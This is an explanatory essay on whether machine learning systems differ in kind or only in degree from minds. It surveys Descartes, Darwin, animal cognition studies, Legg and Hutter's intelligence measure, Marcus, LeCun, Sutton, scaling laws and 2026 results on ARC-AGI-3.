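# Robustness, common sense, reasoning and agency as tests of whether machine intelligence differs in kind

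## What it means to say that intelligence differs in kind

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems use it, including chatbots that answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Some critics hold that these systems differ in kind from intelligent beings, so making them bigger and training them on more data will not close the gap. They think the systems lack robustness when conditions change, common sense, reasoning and agent-like behaviour. Other researchers answer that each of these is a matter of degree, and that AI systems have been improving on all four. The disagreement is much older than computers, and its earlier forms make it fairly clear what each side is claiming.

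### Descartes, Darwin and a reply to Darwin

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined a machine that looked like a human body and copied human actions as closely as possible. He thought two tests would still expose it, one of which was language. The machine might utter words, and even cry out in pain when touched in a certain spot, but he thought it could not arrange words in new ways to reply to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can.

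Descartes's other test was range. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He called reason a "universal instrument" that can be used in every situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements for every situation in life. A clock measures time more exactly than any person, but Descartes took such isolated excellence as a sign that reason was absent, because a mind that produced it would surpass us at everything else too. He applied both tests to animals and concluded that they have no reason at all, rather than less of it than people.

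The language test was a forerunner of Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by their conversation. It no longer separates people from machines in the form Descartes gave it, because a present-day chatbot arranges words to fit almost anything a person types. The test of range has lasted better, but its supporting argument is weaker than it looks. The argument rests on the number of parts a machine would need, so it does not rule out a machine with an enormous number of parts, or with one mechanism that served many purposes.

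Charles Darwin took the opposite view of animals in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He granted that the gap between the human mind and that of the highest animal was immense, but called it "one of degree and not of kind". He argued that memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in animals, sometimes only in rudimentary form. An ape can plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but it cannot conceive of shaping the stone into a tool. Darwin also pointed out that nobody can name the age at which an infant becomes capable of abstraction or conscious of itself, although every normal adult is both.

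Most researchers who compare animal and human minds have since sided with Darwin. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) disagreed in *Darwin’s mistake*. They accepted that animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive, such as which individual dominates which, but argued that only humans reason about relations between relations. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest and a doghouse look nothing alike. To see this, the child has to treat a role (the home of something) as separate from whatever fills it. Penn and colleagues compared this ability to a physical symbol system, an idea from early AI. Such a system builds structured expressions out of symbols and works on their structure, whatever the symbols stand for. It represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" as the same relation with John and Mary swapped.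 They argued that human minds approximate such a system well, while animal minds do so poorly or, in some respects, not at all.

The paper contradicts Darwin less clearly than its title suggests. In a note, Penn and colleagues concede that all differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree, and they describe their own hypothesis as a substantial difference in the degree to which minds approximate a symbol system. They still claim a difference in kind in the sense that a larger brain alone would not have produced it. They cite a computer model of human analogy-making that needed additional machinery, on top of a simpler memory, to reason about roles, and they infer that this ability probably did not arise as a by-product of brain size or processing capacity alone.

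### Three things the phrase can mean

"Different in kind" can mean that two creatures produce the same answers by different mechanisms. Scores on a familiar test will not reveal this, but changing the test may, provided the two mechanisms lead to different errors. In a 2001 experiment by Fagot and colleagues, described by Penn and colleagues, two baboons and two people saw a sample display of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and had to choose another display that matched it in that respect. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample from 16 icons to 2, the people did about as well as before. The baboons kept their score on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" ones.

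The pattern makes sense if the baboons were responding to the amount of variety on the screen. A standard measure of variety is Shannon's entropy, which is zero for any display of identical icons, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from zero. A baboon with a weaker version of the human concept would presumably have made mistakes on both kinds of trial. Two baboons are a very small sample, but other studies have also found that pigeons and baboons do much better with 16 items than with 2. The amount of variety affects people somewhat too, but most of them distinguish sharply between displays with no variety and displays with any.

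In a second sense, a difference in kind is a threshold. Both creatures sit on one scale, and a new ability appears past some point on it, much as water turns to ice at a particular temperature. Telling a threshold from a difference in degree requires measuring the ability at many points along the scale to see whether it climbs steadily or stays flat and then rises sharply. For human evolution, the intermediate cases no longer exist. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary on the paper by Penn and colleagues, attributes the apparent gap between human and animal minds to the extinction of every closely related hominid. If they were all alive, the change might look gradual. Intermediate cases are easier to get in machine learning, since a laboratory can train the same design at many sizes and test each one.

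The boldest claim is that no amount of training would supply the missing capacity. The relevant evidence is that errors stop shrinking well short of the goal as researchers add more of the same sort of training. Statistics has a similar limit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses what economists call identification problems, which are gaps in knowledge that a larger sample does not reduce. For example, the Current Population Survey, a major US government survey, had a household response rate of 67.1% in July 2025. Suppose that 60% of the households that respond to a survey with that response rate answer yes to some question. The households that did not respond might all have answered yes, or all no, so the true share lies anywhere between about 40% and 73%. Surveying ten times as many households at the same response rate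 would not narrow that range. Only another sort of data, such as administrative records, or an assumption about the households that did not respond can narrow it.

This limit applies to people as much as to machines, so the example does not show a difference between them, though Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning will handle such problems better than people do. The example does show that claims about ceilings need careful wording, because more data of the same kind will not remove the limit, but a different kind of data may. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, raised a related doubt about animals. Nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and animals given those experiences might get further than any has so far. Failure after extensive training is therefore evidence, but not proof,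 that a capacity is missing, while one clear success would disprove the claim that it is.

The dispute about machine learning is mostly about what training can supply. A difference in kind, in the strict sense, is one that more of the same ability, data or computing power would not remove. A difference in degree is a difference in how much of a shared ability each system has, so a threshold that a larger system can cross is a difference in degree, however sudden the crossing looks. A different mechanism counts as a difference in kind only if more of the same training would neither change it nor make up for it.

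### A scale with room only for degrees

The clearest statement of the view that intelligence is one quantity is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychology and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

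The agent, π, is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.

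K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every additional bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The weighted rewards add up to a single number, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon).

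The sum depends only on the reward the agent collects. If one agent reasons and another looks up its answers in a gigantic table, and they collect the same reward in every environment, they have the same universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter intended this. They put no limits on the agent's internal workings and treat intelligence as the effect of capacities, whatever those are. An agent that entirely lacks some capacity collects less reward wherever that capacity is useful, so its score is somewhat lower. The scale has no threshold unless somebody chooses to draw one.

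In the resulting ranking, an agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can do nothing outside chess. Agents that remember more steps or look further ahead generally score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It weighs every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Descartes would have concluded that Deep Blue, like his clock, has no reason, while Legg and Hutter conclude that it has very little intelligence.

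No program can compute K in general, so Υ can only be approximated. Dominitz and Manski object to the weights because they know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. With other weights, the ranking of two agents could reverse.

A deeper objection is that two things can be ranked on a common scale without being alike, as birds and aeroplanes can be ranked by speed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued similarly in a talk summarised by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. She called it a fallacy to place narrow AI, which does one task, on a continuum with general AI, since advances in one may not carry over to the other. She also doubted that anyone can describe intelligence "purely", without regard to the limitations and goals of a particular sort of agent.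 Legg and Hutter's measure does not refute her, because it records performance and she was talking about what produces it.

### How researchers test machines, and the four markers

Researchers fit a machine-learning system to training data, then try it on test data, which are examples they held back. Both sets usually come from the same distribution, meaning which cases occur and how often. Photographs of sunny streets follow one distribution, and photographs of snowy roads at night follow another. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed scoring method that researchers use to compare systems.

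Most of the recent argument concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers gather training text from much of the public internet, so the text can easily include questions from a published benchmark. This is called contamination, and it means that a high score may reflect memorized answers.

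A marker is a property that people take to show that a system is intelligent. Critics chose their four markers, robustness, common sense, reasoning and agency, partly by looking at what machines did badly. In 2021, Millhouse and colleagues could still describe a field whose programs had beaten grandmasters at difficult games but struggled with what people and other animals find obvious. They traced the puzzle to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remarked in 1988 that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests more easily than they acquire a one-year-old's perception and mobility. A list based on machines' weaknesses risks going out of date as machines improve. But the four also have a rationale that does not depend on the year, because each should be hard to fake with a set of narrow skills.

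Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when the data in use differ from the training data, or when someone deliberately alters the inputs. It is the closest counterpart to Descartes's test of range. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules of chess had changed, while Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers reworked it.

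Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that nearly all adults share, together with the ability to apply it. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of a 2021 book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, gives the example of a coffee mug. Its owner could list facts about it endlessly, but when a draught blows through the window, the only one that matters is that the mug will hold down paper. The reviewer thinks that picking out the relevant fact in an open-ended world is a different kind of activity from playing a game, however difficult the game.

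Reasoning means drawing conclusions that follow from what is given, including in cases unlike any seen before. Critics chose it as a test because a system trained on a vast amount of text might repeat other people's conclusions without reasoning itself. Researchers studying animals had already run into the same difficulty when baboons passed a test of "same" and "different", apparently without having either concept.

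Agent-like behaviour is directed at goals and adapts when circumstances change, but accounts differ on what else it requires. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues summarise, the philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that even insect larvae carry out tasks competently without understanding their purpose. He took intelligence to be knowing "what to do when you don't know what to do", which meant choosing sensibly among many rules of thumb and noticing when the one in use has stopped working.

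## The case that machine learning lacks a mechanism that minds have

Several critics name something that minds have and current networks lack. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has the most specific proposal and has defended versions of it since the 1990s.

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) began with a pattern of errors that Marcus called "pointillistic" intelligence, in which a system succeeds in many cases but fails, somewhat unpredictably, in others that look much the same. One image classifier recognized most school buses but missed one lying on its side on a snowy road. A reading program correctly named the quarterback who was 38 in a certain Super Bowl, but named the wrong man after researchers added an irrelevant sentence about another quarterback in an invented game. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was given a text in which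 six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and it answered that there were "seventeen" frogs on the log. It also placed some clothes "at my mom's house" after the text had said they were left at the dry cleaner's.

GPT-2 answered the first question with a number and the second with a place. Marcus concluded that it had learned what sort of word tends to come next but did not keep track of the frogs or the clothes. Today's chatbots handle both questions easily, but that does not refute his claim, which was about the cause of such errors. He expected the errors to keep appearing in new places as long as the cause remained.

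### A rule that a network failed to learn

Marcus explains the cause with a small example. A learner sees four pairs of binary numbers: 0010 gives 0010, 1000 gives 1000, 1010 gives 1010 and 0100 gives 0100. People quickly notice that the output copies the input and expect 1111 to give 1111. Marcus gave the problem to a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network in which layers of simple units pass numbers forward along weighted connections. It learned the training pairs, which all use even numbers (those ending in 0), and handled new even numbers such as 1110 and 0110. Given odd numbers, it typically changed the final 1 to 0, turning 0011 into 0010, 1001 into 1000 and 1111 into 1110.

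The reason lies in how such networks learn. The usual method, backpropagation, changes each connection after every example by

Δw = η × δ × x

Here w is the strength of the connection, x is the signal it carries, δ is the error the method attributes to the receiving unit, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The last digit of the input is 0 in every training example, so x is 0 for the connections leading from that digit, and they never change. The last digit of the output should also always be 0, so training pushes that output unit towards 0 whatever the rest of the input is. Learning to copy the first digit does not help with the last, because each output has its own connections. Marcus reported in 1998 that extra layers and extra units made no difference.

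He concluded from this that such networks memorize their examples and interpolate between them, so they handle new cases that fall among their training examples but do badly on cases outside that range. He cites a system that could correctly add up a string of up to six ones but failed with seven or more.

Marcus argues that the networks lack operations over variables. In the equation y = x + 2, x is a variable that can stand for any number. Binding x to a particular number, such as 3, gives an answer, and the addition works equally well for a number nobody has tried. Ordinary computer programs work this way, so a programmer who writes an instruction to copy x doesn't need to test it separately on odd numbers. Marcus thinks that minds do something similar. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could pick up the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognize it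 in strings made entirely of new syllables. He also mentions honeybees, which seem able to work out the sun's position in lighting conditions they have never experienced. He therefore draws the boundary differently from Penn and colleagues, who thought that only human minds come close to a symbol system.

One weakness of the copying example is that its training pairs fit more than one rule. "Copy the input" fits all four pairs, but so does "copy the first three digits and then write 0", and another thousand even numbers would not decide between them. People decide by assuming that all four positions work alike. An engineer can build the same assumption into a network without giving it any symbols. Convolutional networks, developed for recognizing images, apply one small set of connections at every position, so one that learns to copy the first digit also learns to copy the last. Transformers,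 the design behind today's LLMs, likewise apply the same weights at every position in a text.

Marcus accepts that engineers could patch this case in many ways, and he adds in a note that success depends heavily on how the problem is represented. The example therefore shows that a learner needs suitable assumptions to go beyond its data, which few researchers would deny, but not that those assumptions have to take the form of variables and symbols.

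### The four steps of Marcus's programme

Marcus thought AI needed four things. The first was a hybrid architecture, which joins symbols to a network that learns. He wanted to keep networks because operations over variables do not explain how anything gets learned. Hybrids had a respectable record by 2020. AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, used neural networks to evaluate positions and a conventional search tree to explore moves, and it played worse with the networks alone. Google Search combined neural networks with a large symbolic graph of facts.

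The second step is large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal. Nearly everyone knows that if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape. People apply this rule to bottles of any colour and to drinks they have never come across, and they readily extend it to a bottle full of ball bearings. GPT-2 completed a sentence about a broken bottle of water by predicting that the water would "probably roll". Marcus thinks systems should not have to learn all such knowledge from examples. In 2025 he was still suggesting that developers build in basic concepts such as time, space and causality, to give systems a better starting point for organizing their data (quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, 2025).

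Reasoning, the third, applies this knowledge to unprecedented situations. Marcus's example is the Apollo 13 mission, when people had to improvise a repair to an air filter while the astronauts were running out of air. A system that learns by trial and error over millions of attempts seems poorly suited to finding a solution that is needed only once.

The last and central step in the programme is the cognitive model, an internal record of what exists in a situation, what properties each thing has and how the things are related. A video game stores where each character is and what it is carrying, updates this record after each move, and uses it to work out whether two characters have collided. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, kept a similar record of toy blocks on a table and could reason about what would happen as they moved. A reader who wants to know where the dry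 cleaning is must likewise record that the clothes went to the shop and have not left it. Marcus said his strongest claim was that AI systems without detailed, structured models of this sort "will forever resemble GPT-2".

Marcus's main opponent in the paper is Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards by trial and error. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples all came from closed-ended tasks, such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. That was a fair description of the record in 2020, but it is harder to defend now that people ask a single chatbot about almost any subject.

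### Why people learn from so little

Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argued from the speed of human learning. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind had trained a network to play dozens of Atari games using only the screen and the score. The network had about 924 hours of experience of each game, while the professional player DeepMind used for comparison had practised for about two, but the original network scored less than a tenth as much as the player at Frostbite. Improved versions nearly caught up but needed just as many hours. Lake and colleagues also imagined changing the goal, for instance to get the lowest possible score or to beat a friend by as little as possible. They argued that a person who knew the game could try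 this immediately, while the network would need extensive retraining.

They thought people manage this by bringing certain ingredients to any new task. Two appear in infancy: an intuitive physics, in which objects persist and do not pass through one another, and an intuitive psychology, in which other people have goals and beliefs. The other three help people build on these. People form causal models of how the things they observe came about. They make new ideas by recombining old parts, which is called compositionality. And they learn to learn, so experience with earlier tasks speeds up later ones.

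Handwriting shows how the last three fit together. A person who sees a single example of an unfamiliar letter can usually recognize other examples and write new ones. In 2015, Lake and two colleagues described a program that recognized such letters about as well as people did. It represented each letter as a sequence of pen strokes, roughly the way the letter was written. It assembled the strokes from reusable parts and had learned from other alphabets what strokes are usually like.

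Comparing 924 hours with two is not quite fair, however, because the professional had spent a lifetime looking at objects and had surely played other video games, whereas the network started with random connections. The gap shows how much prior knowledge helps, but that knowledge need not come from evolution or a designer. An LLM that has trained on an enormous amount of text and is then given a new game is a closer match to the human player than DeepMind's network was.

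### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) traced people's repeated overestimates of AI progress to four fallacies. One such overestimate was Herbert Simon's prediction in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The first fallacy is the assumption, discussed earlier, that narrow and general AI lie on one continuum. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called it the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Commentators had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general AI, but Mitchell thought that the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense.

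Another fallacy is to assume that what people find easy must be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Researchers at DeepMind described Go as one of the most challenging domains. As Mitchell notes, Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine because it requires acting, language and some idea of what other people are thinking.

Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976. A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell applies the same point to benchmarks. When a program beats people on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its name, newspapers report that computers read better than people do. But the program may have found a shortcut, a rule that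 gets the test questions right without the skill the test is supposed to measure. The remaining fallacy is that intelligence is entirely in the brain and doesn't need a body.

These are good reasons to discount predictions, but they do not show that any particular mechanism is missing, and Mitchell did not claim that they do. She wrote in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would bring understanding or whether something more fundamental was lacking. Her objection to placing narrow AI on a continuum with general intelligence is also strongest against programs that do one thing. It is weaker against an LLM that can translate, write software and discuss law, though this range does not prove that the LLM is on the right route.

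### LeCun's objection to learning from text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, objects to what LLMs learn from rather than to neural networks themselves. In lectures he has compared an LLM's training text, about 10^14 bytes and more than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun estimates that each fibre carries about one byte per second. That also comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, so the child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as an LLM gets from text. LeCun concludes that most of what we know about how the world behaves never gets written down.

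The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. One moment of vision looks much like the next, while text condenses what its writers already understood. LeCun considers the repetition in video useful because it gives a network something to predict. But Marcus points out that blind children develop rich internal models, and learn to talk about them, without any visual input.

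LeCun also argues from the way LLMs produce text, which is one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. An answer of n tokens then has a probability of (1 − e)^n of being correct, which is about 0.7% if e is 1% and n is 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Reasoning models often correct their earlier mistakes, so the argument is much weaker against them than it was against the chatbots of 2023.

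*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out LeCun's alternative. He wants machines to learn by predicting what happens next in the world, but predicting every pixel of a video is infeasible because no one can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. So he proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns what the system has seen so far into a list of numbers, s(x), and does the same for what comes next, s(y). A second network, the predictor, estimates s(y) from s(x) and a variable z, which represents anything the past does not determine. Training reduces the distance between s(y) and the prediction. Because the system compares these summaries rather than pixels, the encoder can omit unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves.

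If a JEPA's encoder produces the same numbers for every input, its predictions will be perfect but useless, so the training method has to prevent this. Once trained, the system can plan by using its predictor to estimate the results of possible actions and choosing the actions whose predicted result is closest to its goal. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea at Meta with a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories where it had never trained. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds models of this kind.

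LeCun's claim is thus about one method of training. He thinks a different objective and different data would close the gap, but more text would not. Some evidence from September 2026 counts against his claim about text. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest general-purpose model, briefly led a benchmark for controlling robots, ahead of models specialists had built for the purpose. Astra gave exact positions for the gripper, where earlier LLMs had mostly issued general instructions. But it had to pause for seconds between movements, which is far too slow for most work with robots. Its success suggests that a model developed from text prediction can act in the physical world, but it does not show that text alone is enough, because Astra can also work from images.

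### Where the critics contradict one another

These critics agree that a machine needs some model of how the world works, but they disagree about how it should get one. Marcus wants designers to build in a lot of structure. Lake and colleagues want their ingredients in place early, but they leave open whether infants are born with them or learn them quickly. They also think neural networks might be able to implement these ingredients. LeCun prefers to build in as little as possible and let the system learn from observation, a position he defended in a public debate with Marcus in 2017.

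They disagree more about symbols. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, compared symbols in 2015 to the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once wrongly believed light needed to travel. LeCun also expects networks to reason without hand-built symbols. Mitchell doubts that symbols are the missing mechanism, since the expert systems of the 1980s consisted of symbolic rules and were brittle too. They were brittle because the experts who wrote the rules relied on common sense that they never wrote down. Marcus can answer that those systems did not learn, which is why he wants a hybrid of symbols and learning. But since symbolic systems have also been brittle, brittleness in a neural network is weak evidence that symbols are what it lacks.

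In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus agreed with LeCun about the limits of LLMs but criticized his alternative, JEPA, for almost the same reasons he criticizes LLMs. He quoted with approval a commentator who found no structure, physics or causal map in JEPA and thought it would fail once the incoming images drifted away from the training data.

### How the critics have answered the systems of 2026

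After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus wrote in *gpt 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that he would have been impressed by a system that lasted a week without users finding many ridiculous errors, but that users had found them in GPT-5 within hours. In December he told an audience that LLMs were a "dress rehearsal" for artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

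Other people's tests supported Marcus for a while. ARC Prize is an organisation that sets puzzles and games meant to be unfamiliar to everyone who attempts them. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of leading systems was still limited by what their knowledge covered. A few months later, its staff reviewed 160 recordings of two leading models playing its new games, on which both scored below 1%. Their write-up, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, calls one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". The models could be right about what a single move did but wrong about how the game worked, a sort of failure Marcus had been predicting for years.

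Astra did far better on the same games in September, though its score depended heavily on its harness, the software that decides what a model sees and remembers during a test. The notes it wrote while playing are more relevant here. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, expressing how a game worked as logical rules and developing its own shorthand. In one game, its notes recorded the level, the direction a hub was pointing, the lengths of several mechanisms and the exact controls for each operation.

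Marcus (2026) published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day of Astra's release and labelled the whole post very tentative. He called Astra impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was explicitly building and using symbolic world models, after he had campaigned for them for nearly a decade. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, which he called "THE key question". He expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and he complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works.

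Astra appears to have acquired these symbols through training, whereas Marcus had said that engineers would need to supply the machinery. In 2020 he made two claims. The first was that robust intelligence requires symbolic operations on structured models. Astra is good evidence that such models help, since it did much better than systems that failed because they lacked one. The second was that bigger datasets and better versions of existing designs would not be enough to produce such models, and Astra is evidence against this. However, Marcus distinguished networks designed to do without symbols from networks that implement them, and he objected mainly to the field's neglect of the latter. A network that learns to implement symbols is of the latter kind, but its success conflicts with his advice that developers stop relying on scale and rethink their approach.

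The reply is not conclusive, partly because OpenAI has not explained what is inside Astra. The harness also mattered because it let Astra carry its notes from one step to the next, so some of the symbols were stored as text outside the network. People use pencil and paper in the same way, and that does not mean they cannot do arithmetic. Still, the notes do not show whether the network has anything like variables inside it, and a network that writes good notes in a tidy game could write poor ones in a messier setting.

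Marcus also suggested tests, ten tasks from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no system had done any of them. The tasks, which gleem and other users discuss in the physics forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning any published proof into a form that software can check. Another task, learning almost any new video game within hours and solving original puzzles in it, is similar to Astra's recent mastery of games but much broader. Three others require books, screenplays or discoveries worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Nearly every human would fail at those too, so a machine's failure could not show that it lacks what ordinary minds have.

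By November, Marcus was making a broader claim. In an interview described in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said that AI companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023, and that everybody now did it but nobody wanted to admit it. He regards this as neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and symbols that he had recommended all along. Some of this surrounding code became public in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, without the model itself. It had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out.

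The same column explains why this is only a partial vindication. In the old expert systems, symbolic rules held the specialist's knowledge. In today's products, the model supplies the knowledge, while the code around it handles permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. In 2020, Marcus proposed using symbols to represent knowledge about the world and reason with it, a much more demanding role. If any conventional code around a network made it a hybrid, his prediction could hardly have failed, because, as he observed, engineers already used symbolic software to specify nearly every neural network.

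A small experiment comes closer to what he had in mind. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published 2026 paper, Case and Danger built a system that has no neural network and searches for short programs that account for the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it reached 31.53% in the official contest, which Case and Danger report is better than either achieves alone. Part of the reasoning here was symbolic, and it helped. But the contest restricts entrants to modest hardware, so we can't tell from this result whether a much larger network would still benefit from the addition.

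## The case that the difference is one of degree

Marcus's opponents doubt that a large enough network would need such additions. They argue from the history of AI, and their best-known source, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), describes the same pattern in four fields. Researchers built their knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress slowed, and the breakthrough came from people who had built in less knowledge and used far more computing power.

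Most computer chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed in 1997 when a program beat Kasparov by massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more calculation beat programs that contained facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples have replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and simple shapes.

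Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Over decades, methods that can use vastly more computation overtake those that can't, and Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more. Adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program during a typical project because computing power changes little in a few years.

The losing chess researchers protested, correctly, that people did not play by brute force, but the machine still won. Sutton's bitter lesson is about which methods succeed, so it doesn't settle whether minds work differently. It also allows for some built-in structure. Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution, the assumption that would have solved Marcus's copying problem. LLMs are an awkward example of the lesson because they start from an enormous amount of human writing, while Sutton wanted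 agents that "can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have discovered.

### What a scaling law predicts

For language models, the argument became quantitative in 2020, when researchers at OpenAI measured how a model's error falls as its developers spend more computation on training. The relationship is a power law, and one common way to write it is

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

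C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, averaged over a large amount of text. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of 1/2, its loss on that word is 1 bit, and if it gave a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. E is the loss that would remain however much computation went into training, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say.

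The OpenAI team estimated α at about 0.05 for computation, using a version of the formula without E. With that value, ten times as much computation reduces the loss to 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of what it was. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much computation. The improvement is slow, but it was steady over many orders of magnitude, which impresses people who expect scaling to continue more than the slow pace does.

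A lower loss does not by itself mean a model has acquired any particular ability, because the loss is an average over every word. Suppose one word in 100,000 depends on adding up the objects in a story, and a model's loss on such words is 5 bits. Learning to add perfectly would lower its average loss by 0.00005 bits, too little to notice. Learning the names of small towns could lower the average more. So the loss can fall smoothly while an ability improves gradually, appears abruptly or stays absent.

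A good prediction of the next word can also be a wrong answer. Marcus prompted GPT-2 with "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" and counted its continuation, "Spanish", as a failure. In *My Bet* (2022), on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied that Americans don't tell one another that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, a newer model answered English.

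The best argument from the scaling law to general ability is that a model whose loss fell to E would have to predict even rare words well, including those that depend on reasoning. But with an exponent of 0.05, getting close to E by scaling is impractical, and the formula does not give the order in which abilities would appear as the loss fell.

### Failures that later models repaired

Alexander argued mainly from track record. He described a cycle in which a new model impresses people, then a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and argues that these require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model does the tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

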